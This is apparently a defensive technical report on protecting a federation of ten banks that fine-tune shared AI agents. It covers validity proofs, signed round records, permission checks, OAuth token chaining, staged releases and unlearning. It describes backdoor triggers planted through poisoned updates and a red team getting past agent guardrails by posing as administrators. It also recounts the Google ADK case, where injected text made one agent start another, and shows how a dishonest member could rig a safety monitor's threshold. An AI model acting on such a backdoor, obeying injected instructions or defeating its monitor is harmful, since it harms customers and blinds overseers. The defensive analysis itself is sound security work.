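One result suggests that model replacement may be difficult with large language models. When the attackers doubled their updates, the shared model collapsed into meaningless repetition. Among ten equal banks, an attacker would have to multiply its update by 10 to replace the model. A more careful attacker might avoid the collapse, but simply enlarging the update would be easy to notice.

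The experiments are weak evidence that FedGraph keeps the agent useful. On ordinary text, its model had a perplexity of 353, meaning it was roughly as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 353 equally likely ones. Ordinary averaging did far worse, with a perplexity above 250,000, but neither model seems fit to handle bank accounts. In another comparison, adding noise for differential privacy blocked all five attacks, but the model then wrote nonsense.

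### Proving that a hidden update is within a limit

FedGraph requires access to individual updates, whereas a validity proof lets a member show that its hidden update passes an agreed check. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing else about the update. RoFL uses such proofs to show that updates are within size limits. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) is more general and supports any check on a single update that can be written as additions and multiplications. ACORN also combines secure aggregation with validity proofs.

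The table compares these two systems with other ways to protect a round without publishing the updates. VDAF stands for Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions, a design for collecting private statistics.

| Method | What it establishes | Whom the banks must trust | Reported cost | How a harmful update can pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | the update is within a size limit | the server to apply the check | 1.3 to 153 times the computing time of secure aggregation alone | it stays within the limit |
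| EIFFeL | the update passes a public check | the server to apply the check, and more than two-thirds of the members | 2.4 seconds per training step with 100 members and a small digit model | it satisfies the check |
| VDAF | the submission has an agreed property | separate servers not to collude | no figure for model updates | it has the property |
| Trusted execution environment | approved code processed the update | the hardware maker and whoever verifies the evidence | no figure from Kale | it deceives the approved code |
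| Round commitments | which members, total and model belong to a round | whoever signs and checks the records | no figure from Kale | the record includes it like any other |
| Fake-member controls | an eligible organisation is behind each member | whoever admits members | no figure from Kale | a genuine member sends it |

In RoFL, a member first makes a cryptographic commitment to each number in its update. The commitment hides the number but prevents the member from changing it later. The server can add up these commitments without opening them. The member then proves that every number lies within a permitted range, or that the update's length as a vector is below a limit.

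The second proof has to allow for the wrap-around arithmetic of secure aggregation. If the numbers wrapped around at 100, a member could send 10, and its square would count as 0 instead of 100. RoFL therefore also proves that each number is too small for its square to wrap around.

When the limit applies to each number separately, the server can save time by checking a random sample. It chooses the sample only after the members have made their commitments, so they can't prepare for it. If 0.5 per cent of the numbers in an update are too large, a sample of about 3,700 has roughly a one in 100 million chance of missing all of them. This shortcut doesn't work for a limit on the total length, because one oversized number could wrap around and make the total look small.

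The time that checks add depends heavily on the model. With an image model of 273,000 weights, a training round took 21 seconds under secure aggregation alone. Lycklama and colleagues estimate that complete proofs of the length would increase this to 2,250 seconds, while random checks of the individual numbers took 131 seconds. With a text model of 818,000 weights, random checks increased the time from 881 to 1,114 seconds, a much smaller proportional increase because training itself took longer.

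Adapters for modern agents can be much larger. Those in the *FedGraph* experiments have about 16.8 million numbers, 64 times as many as one update tested with RoFL. For that update, RoFL took 157 seconds to create a proof of length and sent 75 MB. If both figures grew in proportion to the number of values, each bank would need almost three hours and send 4.8 GB per round. This would be impractical for phones, but banks that train once a week might accept it.

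### Members that check one another

EIFFeL divides the checking among the members. Each member splits its update and its proof into encrypted pieces and sends one set to each of the other members. A few pieces reveal nothing about the update, but the members can work together to determine whether it passes the check. Error correction lets the server get the right result even if some members lie about their pieces.

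The method tolerates fewer malicious members than the median does. The number of attackers must be below (n − 1)/3, rounded down, so a group of ten banks can tolerate only two. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that the server has a small, clean public dataset for calculating limits. Such data exists for handwritten digits but may be harder to find for suspicious bank accounts.

EIFFeL removes invalid updates and continues the round with the rest. If it had to abandon the round instead, Bank 3 could stop all training by repeatedly sending invalid updates. The server also can't quietly exclude an honest bank, because the records of the check are public and the bank can use them to dispute the decision.

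However, EIFFeL does not protect against a server that deliberately accepts an invalid update. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider this protection unnecessary because the server wants a sound model. That may be true when a technology company trains its own product, but the ten banks have hired an outside operator. An employee there could collude with Bank 3, so the other banks would need to verify the server's decisions themselves.

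Using VDAF would take more design work. It suits statistics that each person submits once, but a model update may contain millions of numbers, and the same banks contribute in many rounds. Kale therefore asks other engineers whether existing or new VDAFs could check model updates. VDAF also needs at least two servers that do not collude, and Lycklama and colleagues report that organisations have struggled to set this up.

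Bank 3 can use RoFL or EIFFeL to prove that its update is shorter than C, but not that it trained the update on genuine cases. It could therefore gradually add a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase and still supply a valid proof in every round.

### Inspecting updates inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment could perform checks that require too much computation for cryptographic proofs. The banks would encrypt their updates so that only approved code inside isolated hardware could open them. The code could run FedGraph or compute a median, then release only the combined update. Before sending anything, each bank would check the hardware's signed statement identifying the code, a step called remote attestation.

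Kale recommends that a federation using attestation specify in the task configuration what evidence it requires, who verifies it and what happens if verification fails. The banks would still have to examine the approved code, because attestation can confirm that the code is running but not that it is free of mistakes. They would also depend on the hardware's isolation, since a flaw in it could expose all ten updates at once.

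A member could also train inside such an environment to prove that it used the agreed program. This would prevent Bank 3 from editing the finished update, but Bank 3 could still give the program forged cases, because the hardware cannot verify that a customer is real.

### Recording what happened in a round

Even if every update is harmless, a malicious aggregator can omit some of them or change the combined model. Secure aggregation does not let Bank 9 verify that the aggregator included its update or that the released model is the one the round produced. Kale therefore proposes signed records for federations that need stronger assurance.

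One record states the task, the model version, the deadlines and the other rules of the round. The aggregator also commits to the list of accepted members and to the combined update. Further records give the privacy loss and link the released model to the rounds that produced it. If the coordinator shows Bank 9 one list of members and Bank 6 another, the two banks can discover this by comparing their records.

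A signature alone does not prove that the addition was correct, because the aggregator could sign a false total. With commitments like those in RoFL, members could add up the sealed values and compare the result with the published total. If the rules also specify exactly how the total changes the model, the banks can detect the kind of secret retraining that Zhu and colleagues tested. But if the rules allow the aggregator to retrain the model for safety reasons, the banks also need a record of that retraining and the data it used.

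### Keeping out fake members

All the limits on individual members fail if one organisation can join many times. An attacker that controls three of ten members can move the average by up to 3C/10 in a round. With enough fake members, it could also defeat rules that assume an honest majority. If Bank 3 registered nine fake banks, it would control ten of the nineteen members and therefore the median. EIFFeL would lose its guarantee after only two fake banks joined, because three of the twelve members would then be malicious.

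Kale requires the coordinator to authenticate members and check their eligibility. He also recommends preventing one organisation from appearing as several independent members, unless the federation intends this and accounts for it. The ten banks could cheaply check banking licences and company registers, which is much easier than establishing who controls thousands of phones.

A licence identifies a legal entity, but that entity does not necessarily make its own decisions. Two licensed banks may belong to the same group, have the same staff run their training and send coordinated updates. The federation could treat them as one member with a single limit C, but it would have to check who controls each bank when the bank joins and after every merger.

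## How can an organisation limit and undo the damage of a harmful update?

Some harmful updates will pass every check, so a careful bank plans for one. Suppose Bank 9 has installed a shared model that makes its agent freeze an applicant's account whenever the applicant's file contains Bank 3's phrase. Bank 9 cannot see this in the weights, but it still controls its account system, its agent's credentials and the version of the model it runs.

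### Three rights for every action

Bank 9's account system can require that each action fall within the rights of the user, the agent and the current task:

allowed actions = rights(user) ∩ rights(agent) ∩ rights(task)

The symbol ∩ keeps only what appears in all three sets. Suppose a clerk who is allowed to freeze accounts opens a routine identity check, a read-only task. The applicant's file contains the phrase, and the altered agent asks the account system to freeze the account.

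| Requested action | Clerk's rights | Agent's rights | Identity check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read the applicant's file | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| search the company registry | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| read another customer's file | yes | yes | no | refused |
| freeze the applicant's account | yes | yes | no | refused |

Only the task's limits block the freeze. The backdoor remains in the model, but the refused request leaves a log entry, which may be Bank 9's first sign of trouble.

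The check has to run outside the model. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, assessed several agents over six months. Many of the agents relied on written instructions to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging the first. The team regularly got past both, for instance by claiming to be administrators debugging the agent. NVIDIA recommends controls the model cannot influence and permissions that match those of the person using the agent. Written instructions are even less reliable against a poisoned update, because the update may have trained the agent to ignore them.

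The agent must not choose its own task either, or it could relabel the identity check as a fraud investigation. Bank 9's case system should set the task when the clerk opens the case, before the agent reads anything from the applicant. Somebody also has to list the actions each task needs. A "customer service" task that includes every action would make the third set useless.

### When the task permits the harm

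Fraud investigations include account freezes, so the account system would accept the altered agent's request. Bank 9 can limit the agent to freezing only the account under investigation. If the bank opens 40 investigations a day, the agent can then freeze at most 40 accounts a day, instead of any account at the bank. Bank 9 could also lift each freeze after 24 hours unless a clerk confirms it, which would reduce how long each customer is harmed.

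Bank 9 could also require a person's approval before each freeze. This safeguard is weak if the clerk relies on the agent's description of the action, since an altered agent could give a false one. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) explains a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that addresses this problem. The system that holds the account rejects the first request and returns a signed description of the action. The agent has to pass this description unchanged to an authorisation server, which finds the right person to approve the action. After approval, the server issues a token for that action only.

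The clerk would then see the correct account and action, but might still rely on the agent's reasons for the freeze. A clerk who approves 200 requests a day may also stop reading them closely.

Permissions cannot make an agent act when it should. Bank 3 could train the agent to pass forged applications that contain the phrase, and permissions would not prevent this because passing applications is part of the agent's job. Bank 9 would have to recheck some cases independently. If clerks recheck a random 2 per cent of cases and 50 forged applications pass, the chance that they see at least one forgery is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent.

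An agent may also leak data through a search it has permission to make. NVIDIA recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those the task needs. This would stop the agent from contacting an attacker's server directly, although data could still leave through an approved service.

### Credentials that expire and cross borders

An agent proves its rights to other systems with a token, a digital pass issued by an authorisation server. If the token lasts for months and gives access to every customer's file, one harmful action can become a long intrusion. A token that expires after a minute and gives access to only one file limits how long an intrusion can last and how much damage it can do.

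Tokens are harder to manage when a request crosses from one organisation to another. Suppose Bank 9's agent needs to search a company registry that somebody else runs. The registry has its own authorisation server and doesn't know Bank 9's clerks. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, set out an exchange for such cases, based on the widely used OAuth system:

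1. The agent gives its current token to Bank 9's authorisation server and names the registry's server as the recipient.
2. Bank 9's server returns a signed grant for that recipient. It can leave out details the registry doesn't need and reduce the rights, for instance to read-only.
3. The agent presents the grant to the registry's server, which checks the signature, the recipient and the identity of the user.
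4. The registry's server issues an access token under its own rules, and the agent uses it to search.

The grant and the access token in the draft's examples each last 60 seconds. Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend naming only one recipient in each grant, because a server that received a grant naming several could present it to a third organisation. They also advise the second organisation not to issue refresh tokens, which a program can use to obtain new access tokens. With a refresh token, the agent could keep accessing the registry after the clerk logged out of Bank 9.

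The registry can use this exchange to check who made the request and with what rights, but not whether the request makes sense. An altered agent with a valid token could still search for the wrong company. According to the draft, most tokens in use are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

| Specification | What it would give the banks | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| identity chaining | the user's identity and reduced rights travel with a request | approved by the IETF's steering group; awaiting publication on 21 August |
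| transaction token profile | a grant based on one transaction, without internal details | a proposal with two revisions over the summer |
| transaction authorisation challenge | approval of an exact action | an early draft |
| interoperability profile for the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) | prompt notice that a session or credential is no longer valid | members' vote set for 26 September to 10 October |

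The publication status of identity chaining comes from the record for the draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues. The IETF reports many implementations, including Keycloak 26.5, so organisations can already try it. CAEP comes from the OpenID Foundation, another standards body.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Two recent incidents show how delegated authority fails in practice. Neither involved federated learning.

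Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that let Drift access customers' accounts in other services, such as the customer database Salesforce. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens, which did not require deceiving the chat agent.

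The thefts from Salesforce accounts began as early as 8 August and continued until at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The intruder exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

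One of the victims, Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and explored it for several days, then copied the text of its support cases on 17 August in just over three minutes. Cloudflare later found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, because customers sometimes paste such details into support requests. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

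Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare learned of the theft only on 23 August. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, cites this delay to argue that organisations lack a protocol for telling one another about revoked credentials. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells products for this problem. The case only partly supports the argument, because the revocation disabled the stolen Salesforce tokens and Cloudflare saw no activity by the intruder after 17 August. Faster notice would have helped Cloudflare replace the 104 tokens sooner, but would not have prevented the theft of the support cases.

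Kolhe's point is stronger for customers who had connected Drift to other services with keys they managed themselves. Salesloft could not cancel those keys and had to ask each customer to do so. The main CAEP specification, published in summer 2025, already defines messages for such events, so the main gap was adoption.

Tighter limits on the tokens could have reduced the damage earlier. Salesloft says Drift's genuine traffic comes only from a known set of internet addresses. A customer that accepted Drift's token only from those addresses would have rejected the logins Cloudflare recorded, unless the intruder had sent them through Drift's own systems. Cloudflare now recommends restricting addresses, giving outside tools minimal permissions and setting alerts for large exports.

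Like Salesloft, the company that runs the ten banks' exchange connects many organisations. It needs to receive updates and send out models, but it doesn't need tokens to the banks' account systems. If it held them for convenience, an attacker could reach all ten banks through a single break-in, without a poisoned update.

### One agent that could set off another

The second incident concerns Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a set of tools for building agents. Google keeps the Python version in a public repository on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change or report a problem. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two flaws that the security company Pillar Security reported to Google in June 2026.

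In the first, one agent sorted proposals from the public and could do little more than comment on and label them. More powerful agents ran only when a trusted project member requested them in a comment. But the sorting agent's account had a trusted member's status, so a stranger could write a proposal that persuaded the agent to post the request and start a more powerful agent. The check correctly identified which account had posted the comment, but not on whose behalf.

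Lisichkin tested this chain in a copy of Google's setup. An attacker could have obtained a token that allowed them to edit other people's comments and submit favourable reviews, and these might have misled a maintainer into accepting malicious code. Google replied that a person would still have had to accept the change. It declined to pay a reward but strengthened the repository's protection.

The second flaw was in a new pair of agents that appeared a few days later. One analysed problem reports from the public, and the other wrote fixes when a trusted member asked. Again, the analysing agent could post the request. A filter let the agents run only two programs, but both could do far more than the filter's designers intended, and one could start other programs. The filter also did not check the files the agents wrote. The fixing agent's environment contained a long-lived access token and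 a key to a Google Cloud project.

Google removed the affected workflows by 2 July and confirmed a fix on 21 July. It rated the impact as lower because code went through another internal review before reaching its main codebase. Pillar Security claims its discovery is the first practical case of one agent being exploited through another in a real production system. Lisichkin does not report that anyone used the flaws to compromise the repository.

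The three-rights rule would have stopped both chains if the request had included the stranger's identity. The sorting agent had the right to start the powerful agent, but the stranger did not, so the intersection of their rights would have been empty. The sorting agent was a confused deputy, meaning that it used its own rights on behalf of someone who lacked them. In the ten-bank example, the same flaw would arise if Bank 9 counted its agent's comments as a clerk's approval.

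### Permission policies and information-flow control

A bank can write its limits as a permission policy, a program that checks each tool call before it runs. The policy might let an agent freeze an account only while that account is under investigation for fraud, and at most ten times a day. Such rules are quick to check and easy to explain to an auditor, but they can fail if their author misunderstands the tools, as Google's filter showed. An agent that is allowed to run a flexible program may be able to use it to run anything, so a policy should preferably allow narrow functions, such as "read file 4711".

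Information-flow control checks where the data behind an action came from. Suppose an agent investigating fraud takes an account number from an applicant's letter. A permission policy may accept the number because it has the right format. An information-flow rule would label the number as coming from the applicant and block the agent from using it to choose which account to freeze.

| | Permission policy | Information-flow control |
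|---|---|---|
| Decides by | the action, its details and the task | the origin of the data behind the action |
| Stops a freeze during an identity check | yes | only if untrusted data influenced it |
| Stops an account number from a forged letter | only if a rule compares it with the case | yes |
| Main cost | writing and updating rules for every task | useful actions blocked as labels accumulate |
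| Remaining gap | harmful actions that the rules allow | influence that came in through the weights |

The last gap matters most after a poisoned update. Labels on an applicant's letter do not record that Bank 3 helped to train the model that reads it. Labelling the model itself as untrusted would block even justified freezes, as happens under MITRE's integrity rule.

Splitting the agent in two partly avoids this problem. One model plans the work from the clerk's request alone, and another reads the applicant's file but cannot call tools. The planner never sees a phrase hidden in the file, so the phrase can't trigger the planner's backdoor. The reader can still return a false answer, such as "the documents conflict", which may result in a freeze. A date trigger would also still work if the planner knows the date. These conclusions follow from the design, but tests with backdoored planners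 would have to confirm them.

### A safety monitor trained by several organisations

Federated learning can also help build a defence. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents FGLGuard, a small model that monitors groups of cooperating agents. The members train it on records of their agents' conversations.

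FGLGuard is a monitor that treats a conversation as a network, with agents as points and messages as arrows between them. It gives each agent a risk score from 0 to 1. When an agent acts, FGLGuard uses the highest score among that agent and those that send it messages, because harmful content often starts with another agent. For example, if the acting agent scores 0.2 but received a message from one that scores 0.8, FGLGuard uses 0.8.

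The server sets a threshold that catches as many unsafe conversations as possible while blocking no more than an agreed share of the safe ones, usually 10 per cent. When an answer's score exceeds the threshold, the agent may rewrite the answer once. The monitor then checks the new version and either releases or refuses it. Each check takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

Yu and colleagues simulated a federation of four organisations. The table shows the probability that a detector gives a random unsafe conversation a higher score than a random safe one. Guessing would give a probability of 0.5.

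| Test collection | Existing detector, trained elsewhere | Each organisation alone | Existing detector, retrained on pooled data | FGLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| R-Judge | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| AgentDojo | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Sharing updates therefore helped each organisation, although at scores of 0.68 and 0.73, many unsafe conversations still look safer than harmless ones. In a live test on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks in which attackers hide instructions in an agent's data, FGLGuard reduced the attack success rate from 40.1 to 23.0 per cent. The share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 57.5 to 65.0 per cent. This increase may be partly chance, because the test used only one random seed and a monitor is not expected to make agents more capable.

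The monitor failed in domains it had not been trained for. Detectors trained on another organisation's kind of task scored 0.54 to 0.57 on average. In the live test, a monitor from another domain never blocked anything because its threshold was too high. When organisations from four domains trained one monitor together, it scored 0.80 on R-Judge but only 0.59 on AgentDojo. Bank 9 would need to contribute records of its own agents' work, including unsafe cases, before it could expect much protection.

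Bank 9 would also have to choose whether to check only its agent's final answers or its tool calls as well. On Agent-SafetyBench, checking both reduced the share of tasks completed from 72.5 to 66.4 per cent and hardly improved safety, so Yu and colleagues checked only final answers there. But an account freeze takes effect at the tool call, before the final answer, so Bank 9 would have to check tool calls too and accept fewer completed tasks.

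The attackers in these experiments were in the conversations, but a malicious member of the group training the monitor might attack the monitor itself. Each member sends the server scores and labels for some of its conversations, and the server uses them to set the threshold. Suppose the honest banks report 1,000 safe conversations and Bank 3 adds 200 invented ones, labelled safe but with a score of 0.99. The 10 per cent limit allows the monitor to block at most 120 of these 1,200, so the threshold must rise above 0.99. The monitor will then block almost nothing. Bank 9 could prevent this by setting the threshold from its own records.

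### Testing and releasing a new version

Bank 9 can pin its agent to one version of the shared model, identified by a cryptographic fingerprint, and install a new version only after running its own tests. The pin should cover everything that shapes the agent's behaviour: the adapter, shared lessons, tool descriptions, skills and permission policy. If Bank 9 pins only the weights, a new tool description could change the agent's behaviour before the bank has tested it.

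After testing the new version on stored cases, Bank 9 can release it in stages. Suppose the bank handles 2,000 applications a week, and the new version wrongly freezes one account in every 1,000. If the bank gives the new version 5 per cent of applications for two weeks, it will process 200 cases. The chance of at least one wrong freeze is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent.

Shadow running is more likely to reveal a fault. The bank runs the new version on all 4,000 cases from the two weeks but only records what it would have done, while the old version does the actual work. The chance that the new version proposes at least one wrong freeze rises to about 98 per cent, and no customer is harmed. The method works less well for long tasks, because it does not show how customers or other systems would have responded to the new version's actions.

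Both methods are good at finding ordinary faults but often miss backdoors. Bank 3 could wait until the other banks had finished testing before it used its trigger phrase. Bank 9 can set the test system's clock forward to look for a date trigger, but it cannot try every possible phrase. It would help if the banks staggered their upgrades. If Bank 8 upgrades a month before Bank 9, Bank 9 could learn of an attack on Bank 8 in time to protect itself, but only if Bank 8 reports it.

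If the new version does cause harm, Bank 9 should first suspend the agent's right to freeze accounts, which takes effect immediately and needs no diagnosis. It can then return to the old version. Restoring the weights does not reverse everything the altered agent did:

- Frozen accounts stay frozen until somebody releases them, and data that has left the bank cannot be recalled.
- The agent may have written false lessons into its memory, which the old version would read.
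- Tokens the agent could reach may be in someone else's hands, so the bank has to replace them.
- Bank 9 may have trained on the altered agent's decisions and sent the resulting update to the other banks.

Bank 9 should therefore record which version produced each stored memory, decision and outgoing update, so that it can find everything the harmful version affected. It should also block rollbacks to versions with known faults, because an intruder who can choose the version could otherwise reinstall the poisoned one.

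The other banks also need to know about the problem. The CAEP events that DeCock mentions concern sessions, devices and credentials, so the banks would have to agree on their own signal for a withdrawn model. Each bank should check who sent the signal, since a false one could make all ten stop using a sound model.

### Why expelling a member is not enough

If the banks expel Bank 3, it cannot send more updates, but its earlier ones remain in the shared model. Subtracting them can make the model worse.

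Suppose one weight is at its correct value of 0 when Bank 3 sends an update of 4. Bank 3 is one of ten equal banks, so its update raises the weight to 0.4. The others then expel Bank 3, and each later round of their training halves the remaining error. After two rounds, the weight has fallen to 0.1. If the coordinator now subtracts Bank 3's original contribution of 0.4, the weight becomes −0.3, which is further from the correct value than before.

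Now suppose a second weight affects only files that contain Bank 3's phrase. The honest banks have no such files, so their training leaves this weight at 0.4 indefinitely. Subtracting 0.4 would correct it. In a real model, though, most weights affect many kinds of task, and nobody knows how much of Bank 3's influence remains in each one. If secure aggregation hid the updates, the coordinator also doesn't know what to subtract.

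How long a backdoor lasts depends on whether the clean training data contradicts the hidden behaviour, so no general figure exists. In the experiments described earlier, clean training nearly removed one backdoor but hardly weakened others.

The reliable way to remove Bank 3's influence is to retrain without it. If Bank 3 joined in round 40 and the other banks expelled it after round 60, they can return to the version from round 39 and repeat 21 rounds. They need the old version, their old data and every remaining member's time. If Bank 3 was a founder, they have to start from the beginning. Each bank also has to discard any local adaptations it made to the tainted versions.

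Federated unlearning is the search for cheaper methods, which adjust the existing model until it resembles one trained without the departed member. A strict definition compares two procedures. Let U be the model after unlearning and R the model from full retraining. For every set S of possible models, unlearning should satisfy

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

and the same inequality with U and R exchanged. With ε and δ near 0, nobody could tell from the result which procedure the banks had used. The inequality has the same form as differential privacy, and training that already protects whole members to this degree needs no further unlearning. For ten banks, however, the noise would overwhelm the useful signal.

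A bank cannot confirm this property by testing the finished model, because it concerns all the models the procedure might have produced. Three narrower checks are possible:

- If the banks retrain, signed records of each round can show that Bank 3 was not in the cohort and that the new model began from a version that predates it.
- If the banks know Bank 3's phrase, they can test whether it still causes a freeze. A pass does not rule out a second phrase.
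- If some of Bank 3's records are available, membership inference can test whether the model still recognises them. This is evidence about privacy and reveals little about a backdoor.

Written lessons are easier to withdraw if the coordinator recorded who supplied them. But if an agent has already been trained on cases in which it followed a lesson, deleting the lesson does not remove what the agent learned from that training.

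### Who is responsible

Cloudflare publicly accepted responsibility for its choice of tools after the Drift theft, although the break-in happened at its supplier. An organisation may also be legally responsible for shared processing that went wrong elsewhere.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, from processors, which process it on a controller's behalf. If the ten banks make these decisions together, they are joint controllers under Article 26. They must agree on who fulfils which duties, but a customer may exercise data protection rights against any of them regardless of that agreement. The operating company would normally be a processor, bound by a contract under Article 28. If it starts to decide for itself why the data is processed, for instance by using the updates to train its own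 product, it counts as a controller for that processing.

Under Article 82, if several controllers or processors are responsible for the same damage from a breach of the regulation, each is liable to the customer for all of it and can then recover the others' shares. A bank escapes liability if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. Bank 9 might therefore have to compensate a customer in full and then claim Bank 3's share. To succeed, it would need evidence that Bank 3's update caused the harm, which is hard to obtain when updates are hidden and logs are separate.

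Article 33 of the GDPR requires a controller to report a personal data breach to its supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A processor must notify the controller without undue delay.

The regulation does not state whether an adapter trained on customers' records is itself personal data, or who pays for retraining after a member is expelled. The banks need to settle such costs in their contract. The contract could also list forbidden effects, require members to keep evidence and report harmful versions, and let each bank refuse an update and stay on an older version. The right to refuse is especially important, because a bank that must install every release cannot use most of the tests and delays that would protect its customers.
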